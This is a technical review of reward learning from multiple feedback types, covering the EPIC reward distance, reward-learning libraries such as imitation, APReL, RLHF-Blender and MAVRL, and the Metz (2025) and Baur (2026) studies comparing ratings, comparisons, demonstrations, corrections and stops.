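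The simplest direct measure is the correlation between predicted and ground-truth rewards on held-out data. It is unaffected by differences in scale and constant shifts, but it can be lowered by potential shaping, which is also harmless. Shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to s′, where Φ is any function that gives each state a number. If Φ is minus the distance to a goal and γ is 1, shaping adds 1 for each step closer and subtracts 1 for each step away. These amounts cancel on any route that returns to its start, and the best route to the goal stays the same.

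Gleave, Dennis and colleagues designed the EPIC distance to ignore shaping too. The first step replaces each reward function R with a standard version:

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + the average of [γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

The capital letters stand for randomly drawn states and actions. Raising Φ at any state changes the first term and the average by opposite amounts, so the shaping cancels. The second step finds the correlation ρ between the two standard versions over a chosen sample of transitions, and converts it to a distance:

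EPIC distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

A correlation of 1 gives a distance of 0, no correlation gives 0.71, and perfect disagreement gives 1. The reward models in Baur and colleagues' main results have average distances from 0.38 to 0.72, which correspond to correlations from about 0.7 down to roughly zero.

EPIC ignores constants added to the reward, which is safe only when episodes do not end early. The theory assumes that they never end. In walking tasks that stop when the robot falls, adding a constant can change the best behaviour, but EPIC calculated from the recorded steps would not reflect this.

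*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) raises another objection. Because EPIC draws states independently, it tests the reward model on impossible moves, such as a robot crossing a room in one step. The training data included no such moves, so the model's outputs for them may be wrong. This matters less for Baur and colleagues, who calculated EPIC only in grid worlds, where their reward depends on the current state alone.

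### Does a more accurate reward give a better agent?

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues proved that a small EPIC distance limits regret, here the return an agent loses by optimising the learned reward perfectly instead of the true one:

regret ≤ 16 · K · ‖R‖ · distance / (1 − γ)

‖R‖ measures the size of the true rewards, and K is large if the agents often make moves that are rare in the sample. In reported experiments, EPIC also predicted the performance of trained policies.

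The guarantee is weak at the distances found in practice. Given the same K, the two agents' returns can never differ by more than 2 · K · ‖R‖ / (1 − γ), so the guarantee adds information only when the distance is below 1/8, which requires a correlation above 0.97. Baur and colleagues' average distances are all well above 1/8.

An inaccurate reward can still produce a good agent, because many rewards lead to the same behaviour. Metz and colleagues found only a weak relationship between how closely learned rewards correlated with the ground truth and how well agents performed. Their humanoid robot did well with poorly correlated rewards. Their ant result is more puzzling, because the agents performed poorly even though the learned rewards correlated highly with the ground truth.

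One likely reason is that the correlation is measured on behaviour like that in the dataset, while training pushes the agent towards whatever behaviour the reward model overrates. A mistake about behaviour missing from the dataset doesn't lower the correlation, but it can make the agent perform very badly.

Baur and colleagues report one mismatch between EPIC distance and performance. In their sparse-reward grid world, combining comparisons and ratings gave the lowest distance, 0.380, but a score of only 82.3. Combining all four feedback types gave a distance of 0.383 and a score of 100. The 0.003 difference in distance is too small to mean much.

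The rest of their results show a weaker relationship than that single case suggests. Across the 11 combinations of feedback types in their table, the rank correlation between reward accuracy, measured by EPIC distance, and agent performance is about 0.7 in the trap world, 0.4 in the cliff world and 0.1 in the sparse-reward world. A correlation of 1 would mean that the more accurate reward always gave the better agent. In the cliff world, ratings alone and stops alone had the same distance, 0.593, but scored 41 and 84.

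EPIC averages errors over the whole environment, but an agent's return can depend on a few decisions. If a reward model is right almost everywhere but gives the square beside the goal a slightly higher reward than the goal itself, the agent may stop one step short. Direct measures such as EPIC are therefore useful for diagnosing a failure, but they can't replace training an agent.

### Unequal amounts of feedback

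A score also depends on how much feedback the method received. Lee and colleagues gave their agents 500 to 2,000 comparisons on walking tasks and 10,000 or 20,000 on robot-arm tasks, and plotted results for several amounts of feedback. Metz and colleagues used 10,000 items of each feedback type, while Baur and colleagues' grid-world datasets held 64 comparisons but only one demonstration.

The same number of feedback items can take different amounts of effort to collect, depending on the type of feedback. At the pace of Christiano and colleagues' contractors, 10,000 comparisons would take 8 to 14 hours. Recording 10,000 demonstrations would require someone who can do the task, and perhaps nobody can control a simulated ant with eight motors. Effort differs even between comparisons and ratings, the two simplest types. In Baur and colleagues' grid world, an annotator sees 1,280 steps of behaviour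 in 64 comparisons but 640 in 64 ratings. The information per item differs too, since a comparison without ties carries at most one bit, while a five-point rating can carry 2.3.

When Metz and colleagues reduced the amount of feedback, comparisons held up relatively well, while results for ratings and descriptions worsened more. They warn that the test may be unfair to those two types, because they calculated the rating bins and the clusters from the full dataset before sampling from it. The results also come from only three seeds.

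### A test with equal budgets

In Baur and colleagues' main grid-world experiments, the model trained on all four types of feedback had 385 items, while the model trained on comparisons alone had 64. The first model could have performed better because it had more data. To check this, Baur and colleagues gave every combination of types the same total, 64 items in most environments and 256 in the spacecraft task. They used an automatic search to choose how to divide the items among the types.

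| Grid world | All four types, 385 items | All four types, 64 items | Best single type, 64 items | Best pair, 64 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff | 100.0 | 61.9 | 61.6 (ratings) | 99.1 (demonstrations and ratings) |
| Sparse | 100.0 | 52.9 | 70.0 (comparisons) | 88.2 (demonstrations and ratings) |
| Trap | 95.3 | 46.3 | 74.5 (comparisons) | 75.5 (comparisons and ratings) |

The advantage of using all four types disappeared in the grid worlds, although a well-chosen pair still did very well in two of them. The mismatch between EPIC distance and score was much clearer in the trap world, where the four-type model had the lowest distance of any combination, 0.478, but one of the lowest scores.

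Baur and colleagues conclude that the gains from combining feedback types persist under equal budgets, but acknowledge that a single informative type often performs best in the grid worlds. Results from their other three environments give this conclusion limited support. In two, every combination scored at least 97, which leaves little room for a difference. In the spacecraft task, all four types combined scored 112.4, while demonstrations alone scored 115.7.

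The four-type model's poor results may be partly due to the training objective, which averages within each type. Even if the search had allocated nearly all 64 items to comparisons, a few stops would have counted as much as all the comparisons together. Without this averaging, that allocation should have performed almost as well as comparisons alone.

The number of runs is also uncertain. Baur and colleagues report ten, but the sparse-reward results include a score of 58.8 with a standard error of 12.3, which is impossible if there were ten runs and each succeeded or failed completely. It matches ten successes in 17 runs. Another result, 70.0 with a standard error of 10.5, matches 14 successes in 20. Publishing the score of every run would settle the question and let readers calculate whichever average or interval they need.

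Even this test equalises the number of feedback items rather than the effort of giving them. Equalising annotators' time would be fairer, but simulated annotators answer instantly, so researchers would first have to time people giving each type of feedback.

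## What do the shared libraries provide, and what do they leave out?

When every team writes its own annotator, loss and training loop, their programs differ in ways unrelated to the question they are studying. Shared libraries can remove some of these differences. Five of them cover parts of learning from feedback in simulated environments: imitation, APReL, RLHF-Blender, multi-type-feedback and MAVRL. None handles all the feedback types, and two libraries that handle the same type may use different formulas for it.

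### Three layers of software

Experiments of this kind usually use three layers of software. The bottom layer is Gymnasium, a Python library that gives all environments the same basic commands. *Reset* starts an episode and returns the first observation. *Step* takes an action and returns the next observation, the reward and whether the episode has ended. A training program that uses only these commands can switch from a walking robot to a driving task with few changes.

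Stable-Baselines3, the middle layer, trains policies with algorithms such as PPO and SAC. Its introductory example, listed on the open-source software index Ecosyste.ms, trains an agent to balance a pole on a cart. One line creates the environment, another creates a PPO agent, and a third trains the agent for 10,000 steps. Stable-Baselines3 uses whatever reward the environment returns, so it needs no information about human feedback.

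The reward-learning libraries sit above the layer that trains the agent. They collect or simulate feedback, fit a reward model to it and pass the learned reward to that layer.

### One experiment from start to finish

The multi-type-feedback library contains the code for the 2025 study of six feedback types. Metz and colleagues designed it to work with Gymnasium, Stable-Baselines3 and imitation. A researcher who wants to know how well ratings can train the cheetah-like robot would go through four stages:

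1. *Train the experts.* Stable-Baselines3 trains several agents on the ground-truth reward, using settings from RL Baselines3 Zoo, a collection of tuned configurations. The program saves copies of each agent along the way.
2. *Generate the feedback.* The saved agents act in the environment, and the program records segments and turns them into a fixed dataset of ratings.
3. *Fit the reward model.* A neural network learns to predict reward from the ratings.
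4. *Train a new agent.* The agent starts from scratch and learns from the predicted reward alone.

In the last stage, the learned reward has to reach Stable-Baselines3, which takes rewards from the environment. This is usually done with a wrapper, a thin piece of code between the agent and the environment. *Complete PR #771 (Tune preference comparison example hyperparameters)* (Kaufmann and Berglund, 2023) revised a tutorial for the imitation library that shows how one works. The wrapper passes the agent's action to the environment and receives the next observation and the true reward. It then replaces the true reward with the reward model's prediction, so if the true reward is 1.3 and the model predicts 0.4, the agent gets 0.4.

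The tutorial then scores the agent in the original environment, without the wrapper. If a researcher forgot to remove the wrapper, the score would come from the reward model, and an agent that had learned to exploit the model's mistakes would score very high. The wrapper replaces only the reward, so the agent can still get information about the task from episodes that end early.

Metz and colleagues estimate that generating feedback takes about an hour for "10,000 steps", which probably means 10,000 segments. Fitting a reward model takes 10 to 30 minutes, and training a MuJoCo agent with SAC for a million steps takes about an hour. Testing six feedback types with five seeds each, one run at a time, would therefore take 35 to 45 hours per environment, plus the time for experts and feedback. They estimate about 500 hours for the whole study on a machine with four graphics cards and 64 processor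 cores.

Because the feedback is a fixed dataset, another team could stop after the second stage and fit its own reward model to the same ratings. The library also includes a simulated annotator that gives feedback while the agent trains. This feedback is harder to keep consistent because the annotator sorts returns into rating bins based on an initial dataset and can update the bins as the agent improves, so a segment rated 7 early in training might be rated 4 later.

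The meaning of "correction" can also vary between environments. Where the simulator can't return to a saved state, the library can query the expert for a better action at a single step instead of a whole new segment. If a paper reported only "corrections", readers would not know which kind it used.

### Seven algorithms in imitation

Gleave and colleagues released imitation with seven algorithms in their 2022 paper. Three of them train a policy to imitate an expert:

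- *Behavioural cloning* copies the expert's actions.
- *DAgger* asks the expert what to do in the states that the agent reaches.
- *GAIL* trains a classifier to tell the agent's behaviour from the expert's and rewards the agent for fooling it.

Another three infer a reward from demonstrations. AIRL also uses a classifier, but one designed so that a reward function can be extracted from it. Maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning fits a reward that makes the demonstrations likely, and density-based reward modelling gives high reward to behaviour that resembles them. The seventh algorithm is Christiano and colleagues' method for learning from comparisons.

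DAgger is the closest of these to learning from corrections, since the expert responds to situations that the agent's own actions led to. But it trains the policy directly and produces no reward model, so it can't stand in for corrections in a study that compares learned rewards.

The common design makes some controlled experiments easier. According to imitation's *Release Notes* (2023), the July 2022 release separated the reward network from AIRL so that several algorithms could share it. A researcher can therefore keep the same network when switching from demonstrations to comparisons. The comparison method also has separate components for cutting behaviour into segments, answering the comparisons, fitting the reward model and training the agent, so a researcher can replace the simulated annotator with a noisier one without changing the other components.

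Automated tests ran 98% of the library's code in 2022. This test coverage is high for research software, but running a line of code doesn't show that the algorithm learns anything. For instance, the documentation's example for comparisons trained an agent to swing up a pendulum, a task in which scores closer to zero are better. The code ran, but Kaufmann and Berglund found that agents usually ended below −1,000, which they counted as a failure.

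They tuned the settings and trained 100 agents with the chosen configuration. The average score was −196. Seventy-nine agents scored above −200 and two scored below −800, so even well-tuned code occasionally fails because of an unlucky seed.

However, the example on imitation's *Preference Comparisons* page does not match that configuration. It alternates between collecting comparisons and training the agent for 5 rounds instead of 60, the number recommended in a code comment. PPO also makes 10 passes through each batch of experience instead of 15, and a parameter that controls how it estimates the value of actions is 0.95 instead of 0.90. Users therefore can't rely on the 100 scores to predict how the code on the page will perform.

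### A benchmark without comparisons

The results table in the 2022 paper had no row for learning from comparisons, and later releases did not add one. imitation's *Benchmark Summary* covers behavioural cloning, DAgger, GAIL and AIRL, with ten runs of each on five simulated robots. A likely reason is that the comparison method still needed tuning in every environment, as library contributor taufeeque9 (2023) wrote in *Add scripts and configs for hyperparameter tuning*. Anyone who uses imitation as a baseline for learning from comparisons has no official scores to check an installation against except those from the pendulum runs.

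AIRL failed on the four-legged ant in 2022, scoring −110, but in the newer benchmark it averages 2,486, which is 98% of the way from random behaviour to the expert. The algorithm can therefore learn the task. The reason for the improvement is less clear, because the environment went from version 0 to version 1 and the training settings may have changed too.

Other scores show that comparing the two benchmarks directly is risky. The expert for the hopping robot had a return of 2,631 in 2022, but the newer normalised scores imply an expert return of only about 204. AIRL's average of 184 on this robot is therefore good on the new scale but would have been very poor on the old one.

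The newer benchmark also has inconsistencies. On the cheetah, DAgger's average return is 1,615 and GAIL's is 1,595. With the same reference policies, their normalised scores should differ by about 0.01, but the table gives 1.017 and 0.963, so the two rows must use different references. The table also reports an interquartile mean of 0.957 for GAIL, which lies outside its 95% interval of 0.965 to 0.970. Neither problem changes the overall results, but a researcher who copied the normalised scores into a new paper would repeat them.

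### Choosing which questions to ask

Because each comparison carries so little information, a badly chosen question wastes the annotator's time. Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh (2021), in *APReL*, presented a library that chooses the most useful questions. It assumes a much simpler reward than a neural network:

R(ξ) = ω · Φ(ξ)

Here Φ(ξ) is a list of features of the behaviour ξ, such as a car's average speed and its distance from other cars, and ω gives each feature a weight. The researcher supplies the features and the library learns the weights.

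APReL tracks the probability of many different sets of weights and updates these probabilities after each answer using Bayes' rule. Suppose there are only two sets, equally probable at first, and the person's answer has a probability of 0.88 under the first and 0.27 under the second. After the answer, the probability of the first set rises from 0.5 to 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.27), or about 0.77.

APReL can choose questions by maximising mutual information, which favours questions that a person can answer with confidence and for which different sets of weights predict different answers. A program that instead selects questions where both answers seem equally likely tends to produce pairs of nearly identical clips. The person has no real preference between such clips, so their answer is hard to predict and provides almost no information about the weights. APReL also offers four other ways to choose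 questions and several ways to prepare a varied batch at once, so that people don't have to wait between answers.

In APReL, annotators can answer that options are "about equal", choose the best of several, or rank them all. Researchers can use demonstrations to set how plausible different weights are before the questions begin. They can also decide which parameters of the annotator model to fix and which to learn from the answers, which is useful when the annotator's reliability is unknown.

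The simple reward lets this method learn from fewer answers. It also gives the learner information that the other libraries' reward models lack, because someone has already decided that speed and distance matter. If APReL needed fewer comparisons than the imitation library on the same task, the well-chosen features might explain most of the difference.

### A common format for feedback

RLHF-Blender, which Metz and colleagues built in 2023, collects feedback from people through a web page. The page has a slider for ratings and a drag-and-drop list for comparisons and rankings. Researchers can switch each feedback type on or off for each study. The software can train an agent while people give feedback, but its developers prefer recorded behaviour because a live session requires careful synchronisation.

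The software converts every response to a standard record with four parts: the behaviour the response refers to, whether it concerns the whole behaviour or one feature of it, the person's judgment or instruction, and details such as the time and the user's identity. For example, a rating of 7 becomes a reference to one segment with a score of 7, and a comparison becomes references to two segments ranked 1 and 2.

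Two teams could exchange such records and still train different reward models on them. The format stores a rating of 7 but does not specify whether to train on it with squared error or the ordered logit. That is sensible for storing data, but a common format alone does not make reward models comparable.

The documentation for RLHF-Blender lists five feedback types: ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections and descriptions. The supported environments are Atari games, small grid worlds and Safety Gym, a set of robot tasks with hazards. Of these, only Atari also appears on the Metz and colleagues project page for multi-type-feedback, their 2025 library. That library supplies reward models for the feedback that RLHF-Blender collects, but researchers would need to add MuJoCo robots to RLHF-Blender's interface before they could study how people judge them.

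### Coverage by feedback type

The newest of the five is MAVRL, which Baur and colleagues published as a package in 2026. The algorithm is separate from the experiment code, so another team can use the likelihoods without adopting the rest. The repository also holds the trained models, their settings and a score for each seed. Readers should be able to tell from those scores how many runs the paper averaged.

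In the table, "yes" means that the library can fit a reward model to that type of feedback.

| Feedback type | imitation | APReL | RLHF-Blender | multi-type-feedback | MAVRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | Yes | Yes, including ties and rankings | Collects them, with links to reward models | Yes | Yes |
| Ratings | No | No | Collects them, with links to reward models | Yes, squared error | Yes, ordered logit |
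| Demonstrations | Yes, several algorithms | Yes, as a starting point | Collects them, with links to reward models | Yes, paired with random behaviour | Yes, Boltzmann policy |
| Corrections | No | No | Collects them, with links to reward models | Yes | No |
| Descriptions | No | No | Collects them, with links to reward models | Yes | No |
| Descriptive preferences | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Stops | No | No | No | No | Yes |

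Comparisons are the only feedback type with broadly the same meaning across the table. The imitation library, multi-type-feedback and MAVRL each use a different objective for demonstrations. Suppose a researcher found that demonstrations worked better than ratings in multi-type-feedback but worse in MAVRL. The two use different losses for both feedback types, so the researcher would have to separate out the effect of the losses before drawing any conclusion about the feedback.

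The gaps also limit what researchers can study with existing code. No single one of these libraries lets them compare stops with corrections. Adding corrections to MAVRL may be easier than adding stops to multi-type-feedback, because MAVRL needs only a new likelihood for each added feedback type, while multi-type-feedback has no model of when a person intervenes.

### Which libraries are still maintained?

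A reward-learning library can stop working when software it depends on changes, even if its own code stays the same. One such dependency, Stable-Baselines3, was still being changed in May 2026, according to Ecosyste.ms. The latest release listed in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of imitation* is version 1.0.1, from January 2025, which fixed a bug on computers with more than one processing device.

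In mid-2025, Gleave and colleagues' repository had 95 open issues, a mix of bug reports and requests. The maintainers had merged none of the three code changes proposed over the preceding year. The library requires Python 3.8 or later and a Gymnasium environment. It is unclear how well it works with the newest versions of Gymnasium and Stable-Baselines3, so a researcher should test this before building a study on it.

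The imitation library switched from OpenAI Gym to its replacement, Gymnasium, in version 1.0.0, released in October 2023. It no longer supports environments written for the old Gym interface, which is the one Bıyık and colleagues describe for APReL. Running imitation and APReL on the same environment may therefore require an adapter, which could introduce further differences.

RLHF-Blender and MAVRL are less mature. According to its repository, RLHF-Blender, by Metz and colleagues, is a preview that may contain bugs and may not run immediately on every system. The repository announces an example with textual feedback but also lists textual feedback as a planned feature. MAVRL has had one release, version 0.1. Its downloadable package is under 200 kilobytes, almost certainly too small to include the trained models, so anyone who wants to check the published results needs the full repository.

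Evidence of use by outside groups is strongest for the imitation library. It had about 3,900 downloads in one month of 2025, and ten other code repositories depended on it. Downloads overstate the number of users because automated systems install the same package repeatedly, but outside researchers have built on the library, for example to compare scalar ratings with pairwise comparisons.

Metz, Baur and El-Assady worked on RLHF-Blender, multi-type-feedback and MAVRL. These three are the only libraries of the five that handle ratings, corrections, descriptions or stops. Uni-RLHF, from a separate group, also provides code for some feedback types. An independent implementation would be especially valuable for corrections and stops, because it could show whether the published findings depend on one group's choices.

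## What has been found by testing several feedback types on common code?

Two studies, one by Metz and colleagues (2025) and one of MAVRL by Baur and colleagues (2026), have each tested several feedback types on one codebase. In both, other feedback types often matched or beat comparisons, and the best type depended on the environment. Averaging separate reward models gave mixed results. Training one model on all the feedback worked better, though so far only in small environments.

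### Six types in ten environments

Metz and colleagues trained agents on each of their six feedback types in all ten environments, using five seeds, which makes 300 agents for the noise-free tests alone. Each seed had its own dataset of 10,000 segments or clusters. The agents used the same settings as the experts trained on the ground-truth reward.

In three environments, some feedback types produced agents as good as the experts. In others, such as the ant and the swimmer, the agents performed well below those trained on the true reward. Descriptions and descriptive preferences generally gave the best results, though demonstrations did best on the swimmer. Across the environments, at least one other feedback type matched or beat comparisons.

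The swimmer result is good evidence that demonstrations are useful feedback because the swimmer's episodes never end early. Length therefore can't distinguish a demonstration from random behaviour, although it might for the humanoid, so the reward model must have learned something about how to swim.

The ant result is harder to explain. The four experts used for feedback scored between 3,990 and 4,306, so training on the true reward reliably produced good agents. The problem must lie in the learned rewards or in how the reinforcement-learning algorithm handled them. That algorithm was probably SAC. The published settings list the ant under both PPO and SAC and leave out the cheetah, but the PPO settings match those for the cheetah in RL Baselines3 Zoo, so that column was probably meant to be labelled as the cheetah's. Anyone repeating the experiment needs to know which algorithm was used,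 because the program standardised the learned rewards for PPO agents but not for SAC agents.

### How far to trust the ranking

Simulated descriptions are far more informative than anything people are likely to give, and Metz and colleagues note that collecting such feedback from people is difficult.

They also argue that their results challenge the assumption that comparisons are best, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. If all six types were equally good, comparisons would come first in only one or two of the ten environments on average, and another type would beat them in the rest by luck. When each average covers five runs, the best-scoring of six equal types would also appear better than it is by a little over half the standard deviation of a single run. The consistently good results for descriptions across environments are much harder to attribute to chance.

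The 2025 results may also understate how well comparisons can perform, because the program sampled its pairs at random. A system that learns from people can instead choose the pairs whose answers would be most informative. Lee and colleagues found that choosing uncertain pairs gave better agents on their four-legged robot.

Metz and colleagues also included a baseline to test whether learning a reward works better than copying the demonstrations directly. They used behavioural cloning to train this baseline policy on about 500,000 pairs of states and actions. Its network had two layers of 32 units, while most of the agents trained on learned rewards had 256 units per layer. If an agent with a larger network outperformed the baseline, the difference in network size might explain some of its advantage.

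The paper plots all these results as learning curves and doesn't tabulate the final scores. Another team can check by eye how the feedback types rank, but has to rerun the code to learn how large the gaps between their scores were.

### Averaging six reward models

Metz and colleagues then combined the six types by post-hoc averaging. For the cheetah, agents trained on the combined reward performed as well as those trained on the best single type and clearly better than the average of the single types. For the two-legged walker, they did no better than that average, and sometimes worse. Beating the average is a weak test, since descriptions alone would usually have done so.

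The other version gives more weight to models whose internal predictions agree. Suppose one model predicts a reward of 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and another predicts −1 with a standard deviation of 0.4. The plain average is 0. Weighting by the inverse of the standard deviation gives weights of 10 and 2.5, so the combined prediction is (10 − 2.5) / 12.5 = 0.6. This helps only if models with low standard deviations tend to be right. The parts of one model learn from the same data, so they can all make the same mistake and still produce a low standard deviation.

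One of the main reasons to combine feedback types is that one type may correct errors in another. Noise-free simulated feedback is a poor test of this because it contains no errors to correct. Simulated ratings, comparisons and descriptions can still complement each other by covering different behaviour, but the larger benefit, if there is one, should appear with imperfect annotators.

### Earlier trials without corrections

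In their early single-step trials on the cheetah, Metz and colleagues averaged two, three and four feedback types at a time. Corrections were the weakest single type. Every pair without them scored higher than either of its types alone, and some pairs came close to the expert. Groups of three also did much better without corrections, and a group of four that included them did relatively poorly.

These trials suggest that a bad reward model can spoil an average, and that averaging a careful selection of models works better than averaging all of them. The main experiments did not test this at full scale, since their ensemble contained all six feedback types, including corrections. The advice to leave corrections out may also not apply to the main experiments, where a correction replaced up to 50 steps rather than improving a single step as it did in the trials.

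Selection is also difficult in practice. Metz and colleagues could identify corrections as the weakest type because they knew the true reward and could score the agents with it. A researcher working with people would need another measure, such as how well each model predicts feedback it hasn't seen. Even that measure would be inconclusive, because a model can predict corrections accurately and still train a bad agent. The project page describes the ensemble as an initial version.

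### One model for four types

Baur and colleagues tested comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and stops in six environments. Three were grid worlds, and in the other three the agent had to balance a pole on a cart, swing up a two-part pendulum or land a spacecraft. They compared their joint model with learning from a single type of feedback and with their own version of post-hoc averaging. The table gives the grid-world scores, on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is a nearly optimal policy.

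| Feedback used for training | Cliff | Sparse | Trap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 comparisons | 59.2 | 80.0 | 78.3 |
| 1 demonstration | 80.4 | 95.0 | 46.5 |
| 64 ratings | 41.1 | 58.8 | 60.4 |
| 256 stops | 84.1 | 90.0 | 46.1 |
| All four, averaged | 54.9 | 94.1 | 47.3 |
| All four, joint model | 100.0 | 100.0 | 95.3 |

Among single feedback types, stops worked best in the cliff world, the demonstration in the sparse-reward world and comparisons in the trap world. The joint model beat all the single-type models, but it also had more feedback than any of them. Its advantage in the grid worlds disappeared when every combination of feedback types received the same number of items.

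That objection does not apply to the comparison with averaging, because both methods combine all four types. Averaging scored lower than the best single type in all three worlds. In the cliff and trap worlds, it also scored lower than the mean of the four single types (66 and 58, respectively).

The gap in the sparse-reward world is too small to matter. Agents there seem either to reach the goal or to fail completely, and 16 successes in 17 runs would give the score of 94.1, so one more success would have closed the gap.

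On the spacecraft task, averaging scored 59.9. In the separate equal-budget test on that task, the joint model scored 112.4 and demonstrations alone scored 115.7. The summary for general readers in MAVRL's conference listing nevertheless states that combining types "reliably beat" any single one, which is too strong. The listing also names rankings as a feedback type, although the paper does not model them.

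### Why averaging can lose information

Averaging goes wrong when one model has learned from data that another lacks. Suppose the ratings model has learned that the goal is worth 1, while the stops model had no data on the goal and gives it a reward of 0, so the average is 0.5. If both models give another square 0.6, the agent will prefer that square to the goal.

A joint model avoids this because missing evidence has no effect on the likelihood. If the stops contain no information about the goal, they don't change its learned reward, and the ratings determine it. Baur and colleagues' maps of learned rewards show that a demonstration makes the model confident along the expert's path but leaves most of the grid uncertain, whereas stops mainly reveal which areas to avoid.

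The trap world may be a case of this. Models trained only on the demonstration or only on stops scored about 46. In the test with wrong annotator settings, every run of the stops model scored 46.1. This looks like the score for one behaviour, perhaps staying out of the trap without reaching the goal. The averaged model scored 47.3, so most of its runs probably ended in the same behaviour, even though the comparisons contained enough information for it to do much better.

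Baur and colleagues also compared MAVRL with Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a method that draws many candidate reward functions in proportion to how well they fit the feedback and the prior. With enough draws, MCMC comes close to the exact answer from Bayes' rule, which MAVRL's network only approximates, but it is practical only for small tasks. In the grid worlds, the joint model already scores between 95 and 100, so a more exact method could hardly have trained better agents. The approximation therefore seems to do little harm there, but this may not hold in larger environments, where errors might build up.

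According to the code release, most of the tables regenerate automatically, but the averaging and MCMC baselines need manual work. A script prints the averaging scores for someone to paste into the table, and a reader has to look up the MCMC scores in the result files.

### The effect of picking the best settings

The tuning may have raised some of these scores. In the equal-budget tests, Baur and colleagues kept the settings whose agents earned the highest true return, which nobody could measure if people were giving the feedback.

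Keeping the best of many noisy trials also inflates the result. Suppose 125 settings are equally good, and agents succeed 80% of the time with each. If each setting is tested in 20 runs, there is a 77% chance that at least one succeeds in all 20. New runs with the winning settings would give an unbiased estimate.

The published scores may come directly from the winning search trials. The grid-world searches used 20 seeds per trial, which might explain why several scores fit 17 or 20 runs better than the stated ten. Picking winners would then have raised the scores of both single types and joint models, since both went through the same kind of search. It would have raised an averaged model's score less if the model's parts had each won a separate search, because nobody would have selected the average for its own score. This could account for a few points of the joint model's lead over averaging,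 but hardly for the 45 to 48 points in the cliff and trap worlds.

### Rewards in a changed environment

A learned reward should remain useful when conditions change, because the goal stays the same even if the best way to reach it changes. Baur and colleagues tested this by keeping their reward models fixed and training new policies in altered environments. In two grid worlds, they made the agent's actions go wrong at random more and more often. They gave the pendulum links of unequal length, and for the spacecraft they made gravity up to 20% stronger and increased the wind.

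Policies trained on the combined feedback generally lost less performance than those trained on a single type. In the grid worlds, the differences between methods shrink as randomness grows. At the highest level tested, 0.8, each of the five actions is equally likely whatever the agent chooses, so every method scores 0.

The test also included a policy that imitates the expert, and it did badly. This comparison is less even because the imitating policy stayed fixed, while the methods with a reward model could train a new policy for the new conditions. Retraining is an advantage of learning a reward, but any good enough reward model would allow it. The comparison between combined and single feedback is therefore better evidence for combining types.

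### No environment in common

The two studies share three authors and three feedback types, but almost every other choice differs.

| | Metz and colleagues | Baur and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback types in only one study | Corrections, descriptions, descriptive preferences | Stops |
| Environments | Six MuJoCo robots, one robot arm, three driving tasks | Three grid worlds, pole balancing, pendulum, spacecraft |
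| Items per type | 10,000 | 1 to 256 in the grid worlds |
| Settings | The same for all types | Tuned for each combination |
| How types combine | Averaging of six models | One joint model, with averaging of four types as a baseline |

Despite these differences, in both studies the best feedback type depends on the environment and post-hoc averaging is unreliable. This agreement makes it less likely that either finding comes from one loss function or one set of tasks. Both findings could still depend on how the feedback was simulated, since both studies used programs with access to the true reward.

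The 2026 result for averaging is not a replication of the 2025 result, because Baur and colleagues built their own version with fewer feedback types and different reward models. It also does not show that a joint model would have improved the walker's results, because MAVRL has not been tested on any of the ten earlier environments. In most of those environments, the agent chooses forces from a continuous range, which makes MAVRL's formula for demonstrations hard to compute.

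The studies also don't show whether demonstrations work better than ratings. A single demonstration beat 64 ratings by 36 to 39 points in the cliff and sparse-reward worlds but lost by 14 points in the trap world. With 10,000 of each, demonstrations did better on the swimmer but not in general. The amount of feedback, the loss functions and the tasks all changed at once, so any of them could explain the mixed results.

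The quickest way to separate these causes would be to run the 2025 methods in the grid worlds, where retraining one of MAVRL's models takes about 15 seconds, according to the code release. A researcher could replace the ordered logit with squared error, keep the same ratings and see whether the ranking of the feedback types changes.

### Evidence from other groups

As of December 2026, neither study appears to have been independently replicated, and no outside group seems to have published results that build on either codebase. The closest independent evidence comes from Larian and colleagues at the University of Utah, who cite the 2025 study but wrote their own code. They studied demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and stops, and measured how many reward functions remain possible after each kind of feedback. They did not compare the types by training agents on them, so their ranking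 can support the other two studies but not replicate them.

Larian and colleagues found that demonstrations narrow the possibilities most when feedback is scarce, which fits the high scores that a single demonstration achieved in two of MAVRL's grid worlds. Corrections did poorly in Metz and colleagues' early trials, but in Larian and colleagues' results with unlimited feedback they came second, behind comparisons and ahead of demonstrations. Larian and colleagues assumed that corrections always improve the agent's behaviour and that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. The poor results in the early trials may therefore reflect imperfect experts or single-step feedback more than a general weakness of corrections.

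Larian and colleagues also showed that even unlimited feedback in one environment can leave the reward uncertain. If two reward functions lead to the same behaviour there, the kinds of feedback studied may be unable to distinguish them, however much is collected, yet the two can lead to different behaviour elsewhere. Their method selects several environments that expose such differences and collects feedback in each. With the same amount of feedback, it led to lower regret in new environments than spreading the feedback requests evenly. Metz and colleagues trained each reward model in a single environment, as did Baur and colleagues, so adding feedback types may not have removed this uncertainty.

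## Can feedback from real people be collected and reused in a standard form?

Both studies that tested several types of feedback on common code used feedback generated by programs, so neither shows how well its methods would work with human feedback. Recruiting annotators for every new experiment is slow, and different annotators may answer differently, which adds another source of variation in results. Yuan and colleagues tried to avoid these problems by collecting human feedback once and publishing it for reuse. Their system, Uni-RLHF, combines a web platform for annotators, labelled datasets and code that trains agents on the labels. Other researchers have reused its comparisons, but it has produced little data of any other type.

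### Five kinds of record

Annotators open the platform in a web browser. The server picks segments of recorded behaviour, plays them as video clips and stores the answers in a shared database, so that many people can work at once. It can pick segments at random, choose pairs on which several reward models disagree, or favour the agent's recent behaviour. To add a new source of recorded behaviour, a researcher writes three functions to load the data, sample segments and display them.

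| Feedback type | What the annotator does | What the platform stores |
|---|---|---|
| Comparative | Picks the better of two segments or calls them equal | Two segments and (1, 0), (0, 1) or (0.5, 0.5) |
| Attribute | Compares two segments on each of several attributes | Two segments and one such pair of numbers per attribute |
| Evaluative | Rates one segment, for example as bad, average or good | One segment and a whole number, starting from 0 for the lowest level |
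| Visual | Marks the important objects in an image | The corner coordinates of a box around each object |
| Keypoint | Marks the decisive moments in a segment | A list of time steps |

If an annotator prefers the second of two clips, the record is:

(segment 1, segment 2, (0, 1))

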